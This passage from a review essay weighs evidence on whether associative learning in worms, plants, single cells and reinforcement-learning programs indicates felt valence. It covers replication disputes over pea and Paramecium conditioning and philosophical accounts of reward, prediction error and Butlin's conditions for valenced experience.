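| It follows an inherited rule | No |

The two rows about habits restate the liberalism objection, because we cannot tell from a habit whether a felt or an unfelt reward trained it. Brown and Birch therefore want experiments on how animals make trade-offs. In people, for example, pain grabs attention and makes careful thought harder. If a bee's pain does the same, the bee might need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose it from memory.

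Their reply is a good answer to the argument that worms undermine trade-offs in general as evidence of feeling, because the worm's trade-off seems to work differently from the bee's. They count trade-offs in rats, fish, hermit crabs and bees as some evidence of feeling, but think the worm's trade-off has none of the features that would make it good evidence. They still don't rule out feeling in worms, and they mention the evidence that worms may learn about places.

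They have not shown why those features matter. Representing food as distinct from its smell is a more sophisticated ability, but a program can do it, and an animal might do it without feeling. Theories that connect feeling with a model of the world would explain why the features matter, but Birch's approach was meant to avoid choosing such a theory early. Zalucki and colleagues would instead start with theory. They would identify the computations that experience requires and deny sentience to any animal that cannot perform them. That would give a firmer line if researchers knew those computations, but most of the evidence about them comes from people and other mammals, so a rule based on it would risk chauvinism.

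### Lasting states in worms

The worm may also have states more like emotions than the quick sums in these experiments. Brown and Birch cite work in which worms sped up and ignored food for some time after an electric shock. Koutarou Kimura's laboratory reported in 2023 that five seconds of current could make worms move two or three times faster for more than a minute, and that signalling molecules called neuropeptides affected how long this lasted. The experimenters suggested that the response might be a simple emotion similar to fear.

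A response that outlasts its cause and overrides feeding is unlikely to be a simple reflex, but a lasting state is weak evidence of feeling by itself. Uncontrollable shock can stop a severed spinal cord from learning long after the shock ends, and few people think the cord is afraid. Brown and Birch also describe a chemical signal in fed worms that changes slowly and strengthens the response to a harmful barrier. Such a signal can keep an animal in one state for a long time, whether or not the state feels like anything.

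### What would settle the matter

The devaluation test is one experiment that would show more clearly how *Aplysia* learns. Experimenters would train a slug to bite for current in its food nerve. Then, while it wasn't biting, they would give it the same current several times, each time followed by a shock to the head. Finally, they would measure how often it bit when biting no longer produced current. If it bit less often than before, it would seem to be acting on the new value of the outcome. If it bit as often as before, the training had probably only strengthened a habit. A second group would need to receive the shocks and the current at unrelated times, because shocks alone might make a slug bite less.

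Experimenters could test whether the trade-off in worms depends on smells present at the time. They could teach worms that one arm of a maze holds more food, put a harmful barrier across that arm, and remove all food and smells before the test. If the worms crossed more often for the arm that had held more food, and hunger increased the difference, a weighted sum of present smells could not explain their behaviour.

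None of these results would show directly that the animals feel anything. To be good evidence of feeling, trade-offs would need to be linked to feeling in people. Brown and Birch say it is unclear whether anyone has tested if people can weigh a reward against a harm equally well when they do not consciously feel one of them. The experiment is difficult because researchers have no reliable way to produce a pleasure or pain that influences a person without being felt, and some doubt that unfelt pleasures and pains exist. If people could make the trade-off equally well without the feeling, a worm's or a bee's trade-off would be weak evidence of feeling. If they could make it only when they felt both the reward and the harm, trade-offs that work the same way in other animals would be much stronger evidence than they are now.

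## Do plants and single cells learn by association?

Plants and single-celled organisms have no neurons, so they look like harder cases than worms and slugs for anyone who ties feeling to learning. But nearly all reports of associative learning in them involve Pavlovian conditioning. In the best-known plant experiment, a breeze signalled where a light would come on, and the experimenters tested whether pea seedlings would grow towards that place. The light came on whichever way a seedling grew, so the seedlings were not working for light as Olds's rats worked for current.

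A positive result would therefore not make a pea a counterexample to the claim that whatever reinforces a system feels good or bad to it. Like learning in worms, it would count mainly against theories that require only learning about value. If plants feel nothing, it would also weaken the case for using Pavlovian conditioning as a marker of feeling. A negative result would shorten the objector's list of examples, but the spinal cord, the sea slug and the computer program would remain on it.

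### Peas, a fan and a light

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each in its own Y-shaped pipe. They trained the seedlings in three sessions a day for three days. In each session a small fan blew through one arm of the Y for 90 minutes, and an hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and always in the opposite arm for the rest. The experimenters kept changing which arm had the light, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would appear next.

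By the fourth day the seedlings had almost reached the fork between the two arms. The experimenters left 19 undisturbed in the dark, and all 19 grew into the arm where the light had last shone. The other 26 received the fan without the light, placed so that a seedling that had learned how fan and light were related would grow away from where the light had last shone. Of the 13 trained with fan and light together, 8 grew towards the fan, and of the 13 trained with them apart, 9 grew away from it.

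A second experiment used 83 seedlings and varied the time of day. Among seedlings trained when it was daytime by their internal clocks, 11 of 18 followed the fan's signal, while all 10 undisturbed seedlings grew towards where the light had last been. Seedlings trained partly or wholly outside their daytime showed no sign of learning, and the undisturbed seedlings in those groups did not reliably grow towards where the light had last been.

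The experimenters trained the two groups on opposite relations, so a simple attraction to moving air can't explain why one group grew towards the fan and the other away from it. But the effect was small. Across both experiments, 28 of the 44 seedlings (64 per cent) trained and tested in their daytime followed the signal. If each seedling were equally likely to follow the signal or not, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. The results were statistically significant because the experimenters compared these seedlings with undisturbed ones, all of which had grown towards the last light.

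That comparison shows that the fan changed how the seedlings grew, but it is weaker evidence that they had learned what the fan predicted. A fan that merely disrupted growth towards light would send seedlings either way at random, so about half would seem to have learned. Gagliano and colleagues checked that the fan had no effect on direction when 30 seedlings had a light in both arms, but those seedlings had no one-sided growth for the fan to disrupt. A group that received the fan and the light at unrelated times would have been a better check. If the fan had scattered those seedlings too, association could not have been the reason.

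### The attempt to repeat it

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the main experiment with about three times as many plants and stricter scoring. In the original study, the person who had set up the test wrote down the scores while a colleague judged the plants. Markel shuffled the plants and left the room, and an observer with no other part in the experiment scored them alone.

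He found no sign of learning. With the fan and light in the same arm, the 61 seedlings tested with the fan did not differ significantly from 60 left undisturbed (p = 0.335). With the fan and light in opposite arms, 42 tested seedlings did not differ significantly from 40 undisturbed ones (p = 0.387). He had to discard about 40% of his plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

However, unlike the original seedlings, Markel's undisturbed seedlings grew towards the last light only slightly more often than not, and this tendency was statistically significant in only one group. Markel also added seedlings that were trained with the moving light alone and exposed to the fan only on the last day, to see whether wind disrupted growth towards light. The fan made no significant difference, but these seedlings had so little tendency to follow the light that there was not much to disrupt.

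Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel's method could not have detected learning. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food because food itself reliably made them salivate. If light doesn't reliably make a seedling bend, the seedling can't learn to bend in response to a signal for light. Gagliano and colleagues suspected that stray light was the problem. Their own mazes had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a completely dark room, while Markel had packed his into a small growth cabinet, where light could leak from one maze to another or reflect off the walls.

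Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, accepted that his closer spacing had produced more background light, but argued that this mattered little because the lamp inside each maze supplied most of the light a seedling received. When he adjusted photographs of the two set-ups to the same brightness scale, most of the apparent difference disappeared, which suggested that the cameras had caused it.

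He also thought the original undisturbed seedlings were the surprising ones. Other experiments on growth towards light usually light the plants from one side for 3 to 24 hours. In the pea mazes the light came mostly from above, for an hour at a time, after earlier sessions that had often lit the other arm. Seedlings of thale cress, a common laboratory plant, have barely begun to bend after an hour. Neither laboratory measured how fast its peas bent.

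Two further differences could matter. Markel used another variety of pea because the original was not available, and his fans ran at 10,000 revolutions a minute instead of 5,000. He thought two closely related varieties were unlikely to differ in whether they could learn, but acknowledged that the original might respond more strongly to light.

Gagliano and colleagues are right that an experiment in which light barely steers the plants is a poor test of whether a signal for light can steer them. Markel's result therefore doesn't show that peas can't learn. But the original result depends on undisturbed seedlings always following the last light, and Markel could not reproduce that behaviour under conditions he tried hard to match. By mid-2020 nobody had published a successful replication. Another laboratory would next need to get seedlings to follow a brief light reliably before adding the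 fan.

Earlier attempts to condition plants date back to the 1960s. Markel, citing a review of this work, reports that most found no conditioning, and that those reported as successes lacked the controls to rule out other explanations. Gagliano and colleagues themselves presented their result as the first unequivocal evidence of conditioning in plants.

### Escaping from a tube

Some research on single cells has studied learning to escape. In 1940 J. W. French put *Paramecia*, which are single-celled pond organisms, into a tube and found that over repeated trials they became quicker at getting out by swimming downwards. If touching the walls is unpleasant for them, the relief of getting out might have reinforced the downward swimming, which would be a case of reinforcement in a single-celled organism.

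In 1994 D. J. Hinkle and D. C. Wood tested this idea with *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to the floor of a pond. Their cells also swam downwards more often as the trials went on, but they did so even when the way out was at the top, so escape can't have been what reinforced swimming down. This test matters more to the liberalism objection than any of the Pavlovian studies, and its result was negative. The neurons that Stein's group and the Houston group trained with dopamine are better examples of reinforcement in a single cell, though they came from animals.

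### Gelber's baited wire

In the early 1950s Beatrice Gelber, a graduate student in psychology at Indiana University, tested whether *Paramecia* would learn to approach a wire that had carried food. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) describe her method in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*. She repeatedly lowered a wire into the culture, and on every third trial she first coated it with the bacteria that *Paramecia* eat. After this training, more cells clung to the wire when it was clean than before. Untrained cells didn't show this increase, and neither did cells exposed only to a clean wire.

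Donald Jensen, another psychologist, thought the training had changed the water rather than the cells. Some bacteria would come off the wire and stay nearby, and *Paramecia* gather where there are bacteria. Samples he took after training had many bacteria close to where the wire had been and few farther away. He also showed that adding bacteria made the cells cling to the bottom of the slide.

Gelber answered that she had routinely stirred the water between trials. She added that Jensen had used far more concentrated bacteria than she had, in distilled water instead of the usual culture fluid. Jensen replied that her stirring was too gentle to disperse the bacteria. But Gelber's trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, where a cloud of bacteria should still have attracted them. This result counts somewhat against Jensen's explanation.

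M. S. Katz and W. A. Deterline then repeated Gelber's experiment and found the same effect. When they stirred the water vigorously after the last training trial and tested the cells again, the effect disappeared. They concluded, like Jensen, that leftover bacteria had been drawing the cells to the wire.

Gershman and colleagues point out that the effect of the stirring has another explanation. An animal usually stops responding to a signal if what it signals becomes just as common without it. Stirring would have spread food through the water, so the wire no longer marked where food was. The psychologist James McConnell objected that Katz and Deterline had not checked what vigorous stirring does to *Paramecia*. He remarked that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze right after being shaken hard.

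Stirring would abolish the response under all three explanations, so the test can't distinguish between them. Gershman and colleagues' explanation also requires part of Jensen's case to be true, because stirring could spread food through the water only if there were leftover bacteria. A better test would be to move trained cells into fresh fluid before offering them a clean wire. If they still clung to it more than untrained cells did, the change would have to be in the cells.

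Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" Pavlovian conditioning. That seems too strong, because the leftover bacteria could still explain her results, but the team makes a good case that her critics' experiments were no more decisive than hers. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn*, Gershman says that the criticism stuck because people already assumed that cells could not learn. He and his co-authors also admit that sympathy for the idea that cells learn has influenced how some people interpret the evidence.

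Even if Gelber was right, the learning may not have been purely Pavlovian. A cell had to reach the wire to eat from it, so food could have strengthened the approach itself. Her experiments did not separate these possibilities, and a yoked control would be hard to arrange for cells swimming freely in a dish.

### Shocks and vibrations

Experiments with electric shock avoid the problem of leftover food. In 1979 Todd Hennessey and two colleagues paired a vibration with a shock, and *Paramecia* came to avoid the vibration. *Neurons Are All You Need* (Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect lasted 24 hours.

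A shock might simply make a cell react more strongly to any disturbance, which psychologists call sensitisation. To test this, Hennessey's group gave other cells vibrations and shocks at unrelated times, and these cells did not learn to avoid the vibration. Sensitisation should have affected them too, so *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) accepts that it does not explain the result. The experiment is the best-controlled evidence of association in *Paramecium*.

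Other evidence is mixed. In 2006 Harvard Armus and colleagues reported that *Paramecia* learned to associate a light with the location of an attractive electrical stimulus. Earlier experiments with shock or heat had given inconsistent results, and at least one critic traced an apparent case of learning to chemical changes in the water. Alzagatiti and colleagues, who think that much of memory is stored inside cells rather than in the connections between them, list several more positive reports in single-celled organisms but acknowledge that some have met with scepticism.

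### Amoebae that swim against the current

De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, used two stimuli that amoebae respond to without training. In an electric field, practically all *Amoeba proteus* crawl towards the negative electrode. Most also crawl towards a peptide that bacteria release, which may be a sign of food. The experimenters exposed 180 amoebae to both stimuli for 30 minutes, with the peptide at the positive electrode. Of these, 53 per cent went towards the peptide, against their usual direction in the field.

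The experimenters then moved 85 of those cells into a chamber that had never held the peptide and switched on the field alone. This time 82 per cent moved toward the positive electrode. Some still did so after the experimenters swapped the electrodes, so they weren't heading for a fixed place. The changed behaviour lasted about 44 minutes on average.

The cells were moved to a clean chamber, so leftover peptide can't explain the result, whereas leftover bacteria might explain Gelber's. Several other controls also supported the result. Fifty amoebae that had been exposed to the peptide without the field later crawled to the negative electrode as usual, and so did 25 that had been in the field twice without the peptide.

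But no group of amoebae received the peptide and the electric field with no consistent relation between them. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, they can't call the behaviour Pavlovian conditioning without fuller controls. They also allow that the peptide alone may have made some cells reverse their direction in a field. One could test this by spreading the peptide evenly through the chamber while the field is on. If the amoebae still moved toward the positive electrode later, they could not have learned that food lay in that direction.

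The experimenters also chose to follow up cells that had already crawled to the positive electrode, and those cells had met more peptide on the way. As with Gelber's wire, it is hard to separate the effect of the consequence of moving from the effect of the link between two stimuli.

The same group found a similar but weaker pattern in a second species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*. Of 160 cells, 39 per cent went towards the peptide, and 71 per cent of those later moved towards the positive electrode when the peptide was absent. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one species, but it is not an independent replication.

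### Taps on a dish

*Stentor* contracts into a ball when something jolts it, and responds less and less to repeated harmless taps. This is habituation, which involves only one stimulus and so no association. The evidence for habituation is much firmer than for conditioning. Alzagatiti and colleagues cite work on *Physarum*, a slime mould that forms one giant cell. It can learn to ignore quinine or caffeine, which it normally avoids, for up to two days. Slime moulds that had got used to salt still ignored it after a month dried out and dormant. When a habituated slime mould fused with an untrained one, the untrained one ignored the substance too.

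In 2026 researchers led by Wallace Marshall at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), published a study in *Current Biology* of how *Stentor* habituates. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that the cell uses molecular machinery like that in human neurons. But according to the abstract of *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), two drugs that block protein production had the opposite effect on the cells to the one such drugs have in animals. The shared molecules suggest that parts of the machinery of memory are older than neurons.

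Doan, Gershman and colleagues released a preprint the same year claiming true associative learning in *Stentor*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, a device gave the dish a weak tap, which made few cells contract, then a strong tap one second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, but this response faded with more pairs.

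Conditioning would produce this rise, but so would sensitisation, since a few strong taps might make a cell contract more readily at any tap. Sensitisation is more plausible here than it would be with a light and a shock, because both stimuli were taps. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would give other cells the same weak and strong taps at unrelated times, as Hennessey's group did with vibrations and shocks. Refractor's article mentions no such control group, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed when the article appeared. Gershman told Refractor that the result surprised him because the evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial.

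The table sets out how each claim stands.

| Claim | Organism | Type of learning | Controls | Replication | Current standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breeze becomes a signal for light | Pea | Pavlovian | Undisturbed seedlings, and a fan with light on both sides. No group had fan and light at unrelated times | A larger attempt in 2020 failed, but light barely steered its plants | Unconfirmed |
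| Earlier reports of conditioning | Various plants | Mostly Pavlovian | Too few in the positive studies | Most studies found nothing | Not established |
| Escape strengthens downward swimming | *Paramecium*, *Stentor* | Instrumental | Moving the exit to the top of the tube | Downward swimming increased wherever the exit was | Probably not learning from escape |
| A wire becomes a signal for food | *Paramecium* | Pavlovian, possibly instrumental | Untrained cells, and cells given only a clean wire | Others got the effect, but stirring abolished it | Disputed |
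| A vibration becomes a signal for shock | *Paramecium* | Pavlovian | Vibration and shock at unrelated times | Related studies gave mixed results | The best-controlled of the *Paramecium* claims |
| The positive electrode becomes a signal for food | Two species of amoeba | Possibly Pavlovian | Field alone, peptide alone and a clean test chamber. No group had the two at unrelated times | The same group found it in both species | Suggestive |
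| A weak tap becomes a signal for a strong one | *Stentor* | Pavlovian | No unpaired taps mentioned in the press account | Preprint from 2026 | Awaiting peer review |
| Response to a repeated stimulus declines | *Stentor*, slime mould | Habituation, not association | No pairing to control for | Several studies agree | Well supported |

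## Does reward in a reinforcement-learning program count as valence?

Biologists disagree about whether peas and amoebae learn, but some computer programs clearly learn from consequences, because programmers write their learning rules. The dispute about programs is whether anything inside them is good or bad for them, and if so, which part.

### A program that learns from one punishment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, a program acts again and again in some environment. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe the cycle. The program takes an action, then receives an observation and a number, the reward. Its state is the situation it is in, such as the arrangement of the pieces in a game of chess. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and later rewards usually count for less:

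*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts as 8.1.

The program starts without information about which actions lead to reward, so it stores estimates, called values, of how much reward will follow from each state or action. After each step it subtracts its estimate from the outcome to get the prediction error. It then changes the estimate by a fraction, called the learning rate, of that error.

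Take a program with one state and two actions, "wait" and "press". Waiting yields −1 and pressing yields 0. Both values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and only the immediate reward counts. The program takes the action with the higher value and picks at random if the values are equal. Suppose it waits first:

prediction error = −1 − 0 = −1

new value of "wait" = 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5

The value of "press" is still 0, so the program presses. Pressing yields 0, as estimated, so the error is 0, no value changes, and the program presses from then on. If it presses first, no value changes, and it keeps choosing at random until it waits once.

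By Rolls's definition the −1 is a punisher, because it depended on waiting and made waiting less likely. The program would also pass a test with yoked controls. If a hundred copies were trained, each with a yoked partner, all the trained copies would end up pressing. In the partners, the −1 would follow whichever action each happened to be taking, so about half would end up pressing and half waiting. The programmer could also swap the two rewards and train the program to wait. Grau and colleagues think an experimenter lacks this freedom when training a severed spinal cord. A few lines of code can therefore meet the definition of valence by reinforcement.

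### Reward, prediction error or value

When the −1 arrives, the program holds three numbers that might correspond to a bad state: the reward of −1, the prediction error of −1 and the new stored value of −0.5.

The stored value is the least promising candidate for valence. It stays in memory for as long as the program runs, whereas pleasures and pains come and go, as Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?*. Similarly, a settled dislike of oysters is not itself unpleasant. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists a subtler proposal, in which a "liking" critic, the part of a program that estimates value, determines valenced experience, while a separate "wanting" actor adjusts what the program does. A defender of this proposal could say that an estimate counts as valence only while the critic is producing it.

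Daswani and Leike equate pleasure with reward, but the difficulty Tomasik raised for the pole-balancing program arises here too. Suppose we add 1 to both rewards, so that waiting yields 0 and pressing yields 1, and start both stored values at 1. Waiting now produces an error of 0 − 1 = −1, its value falls to 0.5, and the program presses from then on. The modified program makes the same choices and has the same errors as the original, but it never receives a negative reward. If reward is pleasure, waiting was unpleasant for the original program and neutral for the modified one, even though their behavior is identical.

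Partly for this reason, Daswani and Leike distinguish pleasure from happiness, which they define as the prediction error:

happiness = *r* + γ*V*(new) − *V*(old)

Here *V*(old) and *V*(new) are the program's estimates of future reward before and after the step. In their example, a relaxed airline passenger gets a free drink just as she hears over the intercom that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her estimate of future reward collapses, so she is unhappy overall.

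Adding a constant *d* to every reward raises the value of an endless future by *d*/(1 − γ). Once the program's estimates have caught up, the extra terms in the error cancel:

*d* + γ*d*/(1 − γ) − *d*/(1 − γ) = 0

If the twin's stored values start at 0, waiting gives the reward it estimated, so it learns nothing from waiting. Its first press gives an unexpected reward of 1. The twin ends up pressing, as the original does, but it learned from a good surprise and the original learned from a bad one. This difference comes from the starting value, which the programmer chose before the program had done anything.

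The error also misses fully expected pleasures and pains, which reward captures. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, describes a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. The cheese is worth 1 and the sound has a value of 0, so the error is 1 and the value of the sound rises. With a learning rate of 0.5, that value would be 0.5 after one piece of cheese and 0.75 after two, and the error would shrink towards 0. If happiness were the error, a mouse that fully expected the cheese would get no happiness from eating it. Daswani and Leike prove that a program that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of 0. They connect this with evidence that people's happiness tends to return to its usual level after a lottery win or a serious accident. This may be right about mood, but a pain still hurts when someone expects it every morning.

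Evidence from people does not settle which number is better. In a smartphone experiment, 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and reported how happy they were every few trials. The average correlation with their reports was 0.56 for Daswani and Leike's model and 0.59 for a model that simply added up rewards. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected reward was close to 0, so the models made similar predictions. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) also models joy and distress as prediction error, and argues that this explains why strongly positive and strongly negative states tend to be more arousing.

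In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, Berg (2026) tries to account for expected pain by identifying valence with "goal-relative prediction error". He says that an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it still feels bad because the penalty thwarts a goal. But his formula for reinforcement learning is the ordinary prediction error, which would be close to 0 in this case. He needs a goal that is separate from the agent's expectations. Animals have some, such as maintaining a certain body temperature, and a departure from one still counts as bad after the animal gets used to it. The two-action program only prefers higher numbers to lower ones, and no particular number counts as reaching its goal.

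De Font-Reaulx gives a reason to doubt that reward in programs has any single counterpart in people. In a standard program, one number both trains the program and defines its goal. He argues that biological reward signals are only evidence of value, much as signals from the retina are evidence of how far away something is. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less without receiving any new reward. If he is right, showing that a program's reward drives learning as reward signals do in the brain would not show that the reward is good for the program.

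### Butlin's conditions

In May 2026, at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin approached the problem differently. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asks what a state has to do to be a valenced experience, whichever number it corresponds to. He sets aside whether such a state describes something as good or commands more of it, a dispute in which Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, defend the command view. Butlin thinks that both sides can accept the same conditions:

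- **Target.** The state picks out something that is happening or that the system imagines, such as an action, a state of affairs or a stimulus. Standing on a stone in one's shoe feels bad, and the feeling is about standing on the stone.
- **Response.** It motivates a response that amounts to treating the target as good or bad. The response can be immediate, or it can be a change in what the system learns to do later.
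- **Further cognition.** It feeds into further processing and does not cause action directly. Butlin puts a question mark beside this condition.
- **Consciousness.** The system experiences it.

The suitable response depends on the target. For an action, such as touching a bruise, the positive response is to repeat or continue it, and the negative response is to stop or refrain. For a state of affairs, such as seeing a beautiful view, the responses are pursuing and avoiding it, and for a stimulus, such as a rearing cobra, they are approaching and withdrawing. Butlin contrasts these responses with that of a person conditioned to turn left at a certain junction. Reaching the junction causes an action, but turning left isn't a way of treating the junction as good or bad. This condition therefore excludes habits, as Rolls's definition of emotion does.

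He also distinguishes valenced experience from feeling motivated. Wanting to get up and dance is not in itself pleasant, though imagining the dance may be.

### Four kinds of program

In a feedforward network, signals pass once from input to output. If the network produces an action and the training procedure then uses a reward to adjust the strengths of its connections, the reward comes too late to affect how the network processed the input. Butlin, who quotes the researcher Andy Han's slogan "Models don't see reward", concludes that the network has no valenced experience that evaluates that input.

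The argument assumes, as Butlin says, that the experience would have to arise while signals are passing through the network. It therefore depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system includes the training procedure, part of it does respond to the reward. The same question arises for the two-action program. If the program consists only of its stored values and its rule for choosing, the −1 acts on it from outside. If it also includes the learning rule, the prediction error meets the target and response conditions, because it concerns the action just taken and makes that action less likely. The error would still feed into only one small sum, so whether it qualifies would depend on the further-cognition condition, about which Butlin is least sure. The boundary is less of a problem for animals, since the tissue that produces a response usually changes itself.

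Butlin's argument doesn't apply to programs that receive reward as part of their input. In algorithm distillation, for example, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) processes a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. It can link a reward to the action that came before it and adjust its behavior. Reward can therefore contribute to a state that evaluates an action, even though the network's weights don't change.

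AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, includes a value network that estimates how good a possible future position is. The estimate affects how likely AlphaGo is to make moves that should lead to that position. So the estimate is directed at an imagined position, motivates its pursuit and feeds into the rest of the search. Butlin counts it as a candidate for valence, although AlphaGo receives no reward and learns nothing while it plays. If he is right, a definition by reinforcement is too narrow as well as too broad, because it allows valence only where consequences are changing behaviour.

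A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in a state, such as the screen of a video game, and outputs a value for each available action. These values look evaluative, but Butlin thinks they are more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the process of evaluating actions and don't feed into it. The stored values of the two-action program are similar, since the program uses them only to pick an action.

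The AlphaGo case is the hardest to accept. Williams observes that a cool-headed chess player can follow how a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. The player's judgement that a position is good is conscious, concerns an imagined position, motivates the player to pursue it and is used in further thought. So it seems to meet all of Butlin's conditions without being pleasant. Butlin could say that the judgement is faintly pleasant, but he says that the account of how valenced states motivate needs more work.

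Williams suggests looking for other effects of valenced states. An unpleasant state motivates people to change the state itself, for example by taking a painkiller, as well as whatever caused it. Lasting moods also affect unrelated judgements. If an animal has learned that one cue means reward and another means punishment, it is more likely to treat an ambiguous cue as a bad sign when it is in a bad state. AlphaGo's low estimate of one position does not by itself lower its estimates of others. However, researchers found these effects in people and other animals, and Williams concedes that some may be peculiar to them. Requiring all of them would again invite Block's charge of chauvinism.

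Researchers have also looked for evaluative states in language models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, including Butlin, recorded which of two tasks the model Gemma-3-27B chose, and found a direction in its internal activity that predicted its preferences. When they pushed the activity for one task along this direction and the activity for the other task the opposite way, the model chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time. The same method did not work on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. Readings along the direction were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when the model played its usual assistant, and lower when a prompt told it to be evil. Butlin thinks the effect has more to do with how the model represents characters than with training on reward. After reviewing this study and three others, Williams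 concludes that the evidence does not establish valence, even of an unfelt kind, because the states might be preferences, judgements of value or role-play.

### Whether the subject must be alive

A defender of the definition could exclude all these programs by requiring the subject to be alive. On this view, things can be good or bad only for a system that has to keep itself in existence, as a cell does by rebuilding its parts. A program does not have to do this, so its reward would not count as valence. Thompson's case for feeling in bacteria starts from a similar idea.

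Butlin replies that animals have valenced experiences about events that do nothing to keep them alive, such as mating. The internal processes behind these experiences must therefore be what matters, and a system that isn't alive could have the same processes. If conscious experience depends only on what happens inside a system, a machine that replicated the processes exactly would have the experience too.

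The example of mating shows that a pleasure need not help the animal that feels it survive. But every animal that enjoys mating is alive, so the example cannot show that valence is possible without life. Someone who thinks valence requires life could also accept that experience depends on internal features and say that metabolism is one of them, and Reber and his colleagues hold something like this view. Butlin's argument therefore works better against people who think valence comes from a useful relation between an organism and its surroundings than against those who think living material matters in itself.

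A programmer can try to meet the self-maintenance requirement by adding a store of energy that runs down at every step and ends the program when it reaches 0, with reward for topping it up. If that counts, short programs can still qualify as having valence. If it doesn't, because the program rebuilds nothing, a defender of the requirement has to explain why rebuilding one's parts should make a state feel good or bad. The requirement also wouldn't exclude the sea slug or the neuron in a dish, since both are alive.

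### Valence in a program that may feel nothing

Butlin lists consciousness separately, and his verdicts on programs concern only the other items on his list. Calling AlphaGo's estimate a candidate means that it might be a valenced experience if it were conscious, and leaves open whether it is. Daswani and Leike likewise disregard whether any program experiences its happiness. Williams calls a state with the right role "functional valence" whether or not anyone feels it, and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for sentience. At the same symposium, Philip Thomas, a computer scientist, proposed judging programs by the quality of any experiences they might have as well as by their performance. The mathematical framework in *Qualia Optimization* (2025) makes reward optional, so the two measures can differ.

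The conditions can still rule out felt valence without any theory of consciousness. If Butlin is right about the feedforward network, its training reward could not make an input feel bad to it, even if the network were conscious. Showing that a program has felt valence does require such a theory. Someone who thinks that feeling requires global broadcast, for example, would have to check whether the program broadcasts its evaluations, which a programmer can easily arrange.

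Berg thinks that evaluation and feeling are the same thing in a system that learns. His main argument is that learning requires a signed error, since the size of a mistake alone doesn't determine which way to correct it. He thinks that once a system registers an outcome as bad and uses this to avoid it in future, there is no separate feeling it could still lack. He compares this identity to that of heat and molecular motion, and he accepts that simple reinforcement-learning programs have a minimal kind of consciousness. On his view, the two-action program would have felt something bad once, when it first waited, and nothing afterward, because it had nothing left to learn.

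However, Berg also says that a thermostat feels nothing, because it evaluates the temperature but doesn't learn. A thermostat also needs a signed error, to register whether a room is too cold or too warm. So by his own account signed evaluation can occur without feeling, and the sign cannot be what makes learning felt. He would have to show that feeling arises when a system uses the evaluation to change its later behaviour, which a program can do with one more line of arithmetic.

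Berg's evidence comes from people. In one study he cites, participants received a fixed dose of the painkiller remifentanil. Expecting relief doubled its benefit, and expecting more pain abolished it. This is good evidence that evaluation affects how much a conscious person hurts, but it doesn't show that evaluation is enough for feeling in something that may not be conscious. Berg also argues that no finding requires treating evaluation and feeling as distinct. The people who learned from temperature changes they couldn't report seem to be an exception. He could reply that they felt the changes without being able to say so, but then reports could no longer show that an evaluation went unfelt, and his claim would be much harder to test.

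## Does an integration requirement exclude subcortical feeling?

A rule strict enough to exclude a severed spinal cord may also exclude animals that many people think feel. If feeling requires open-ended learning or a workspace in the cortex, a rat that has lost its cortex or a child born without one may not qualify. Panksepp and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms hold that both feel, because raw feeling arises in older parts of the brain. Experimenters have removed different amounts of the brain in rats, cats and birds, starting from the top, and the abilities that remain at each level help to show where a line could go.

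### Feeling without thought

Panksepp distinguishes raw emotions from learning, and both from thought. He uses "cognition" for the brain's processing of information about the outside world, and doubts that anything at the level of raw emotion counts as cognition. In his view, feelings come directly from the circuits that produce emotional behaviour, and the neocortex can prolong a feeling through rumination, or dampen it, but can't produce one alone. He also thinks that the basic mechanisms of learning and memory are unfelt, whereas the raw feelings that drive them are intense, though hard to put into words.

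Panksepp describes the subcortical circuits as integrating action, since they coordinate movements of the whole body with changes in the internal organs. His view therefore conflicts with rules that require thought, report or elaborate learning, but not with every rule that requires integration.

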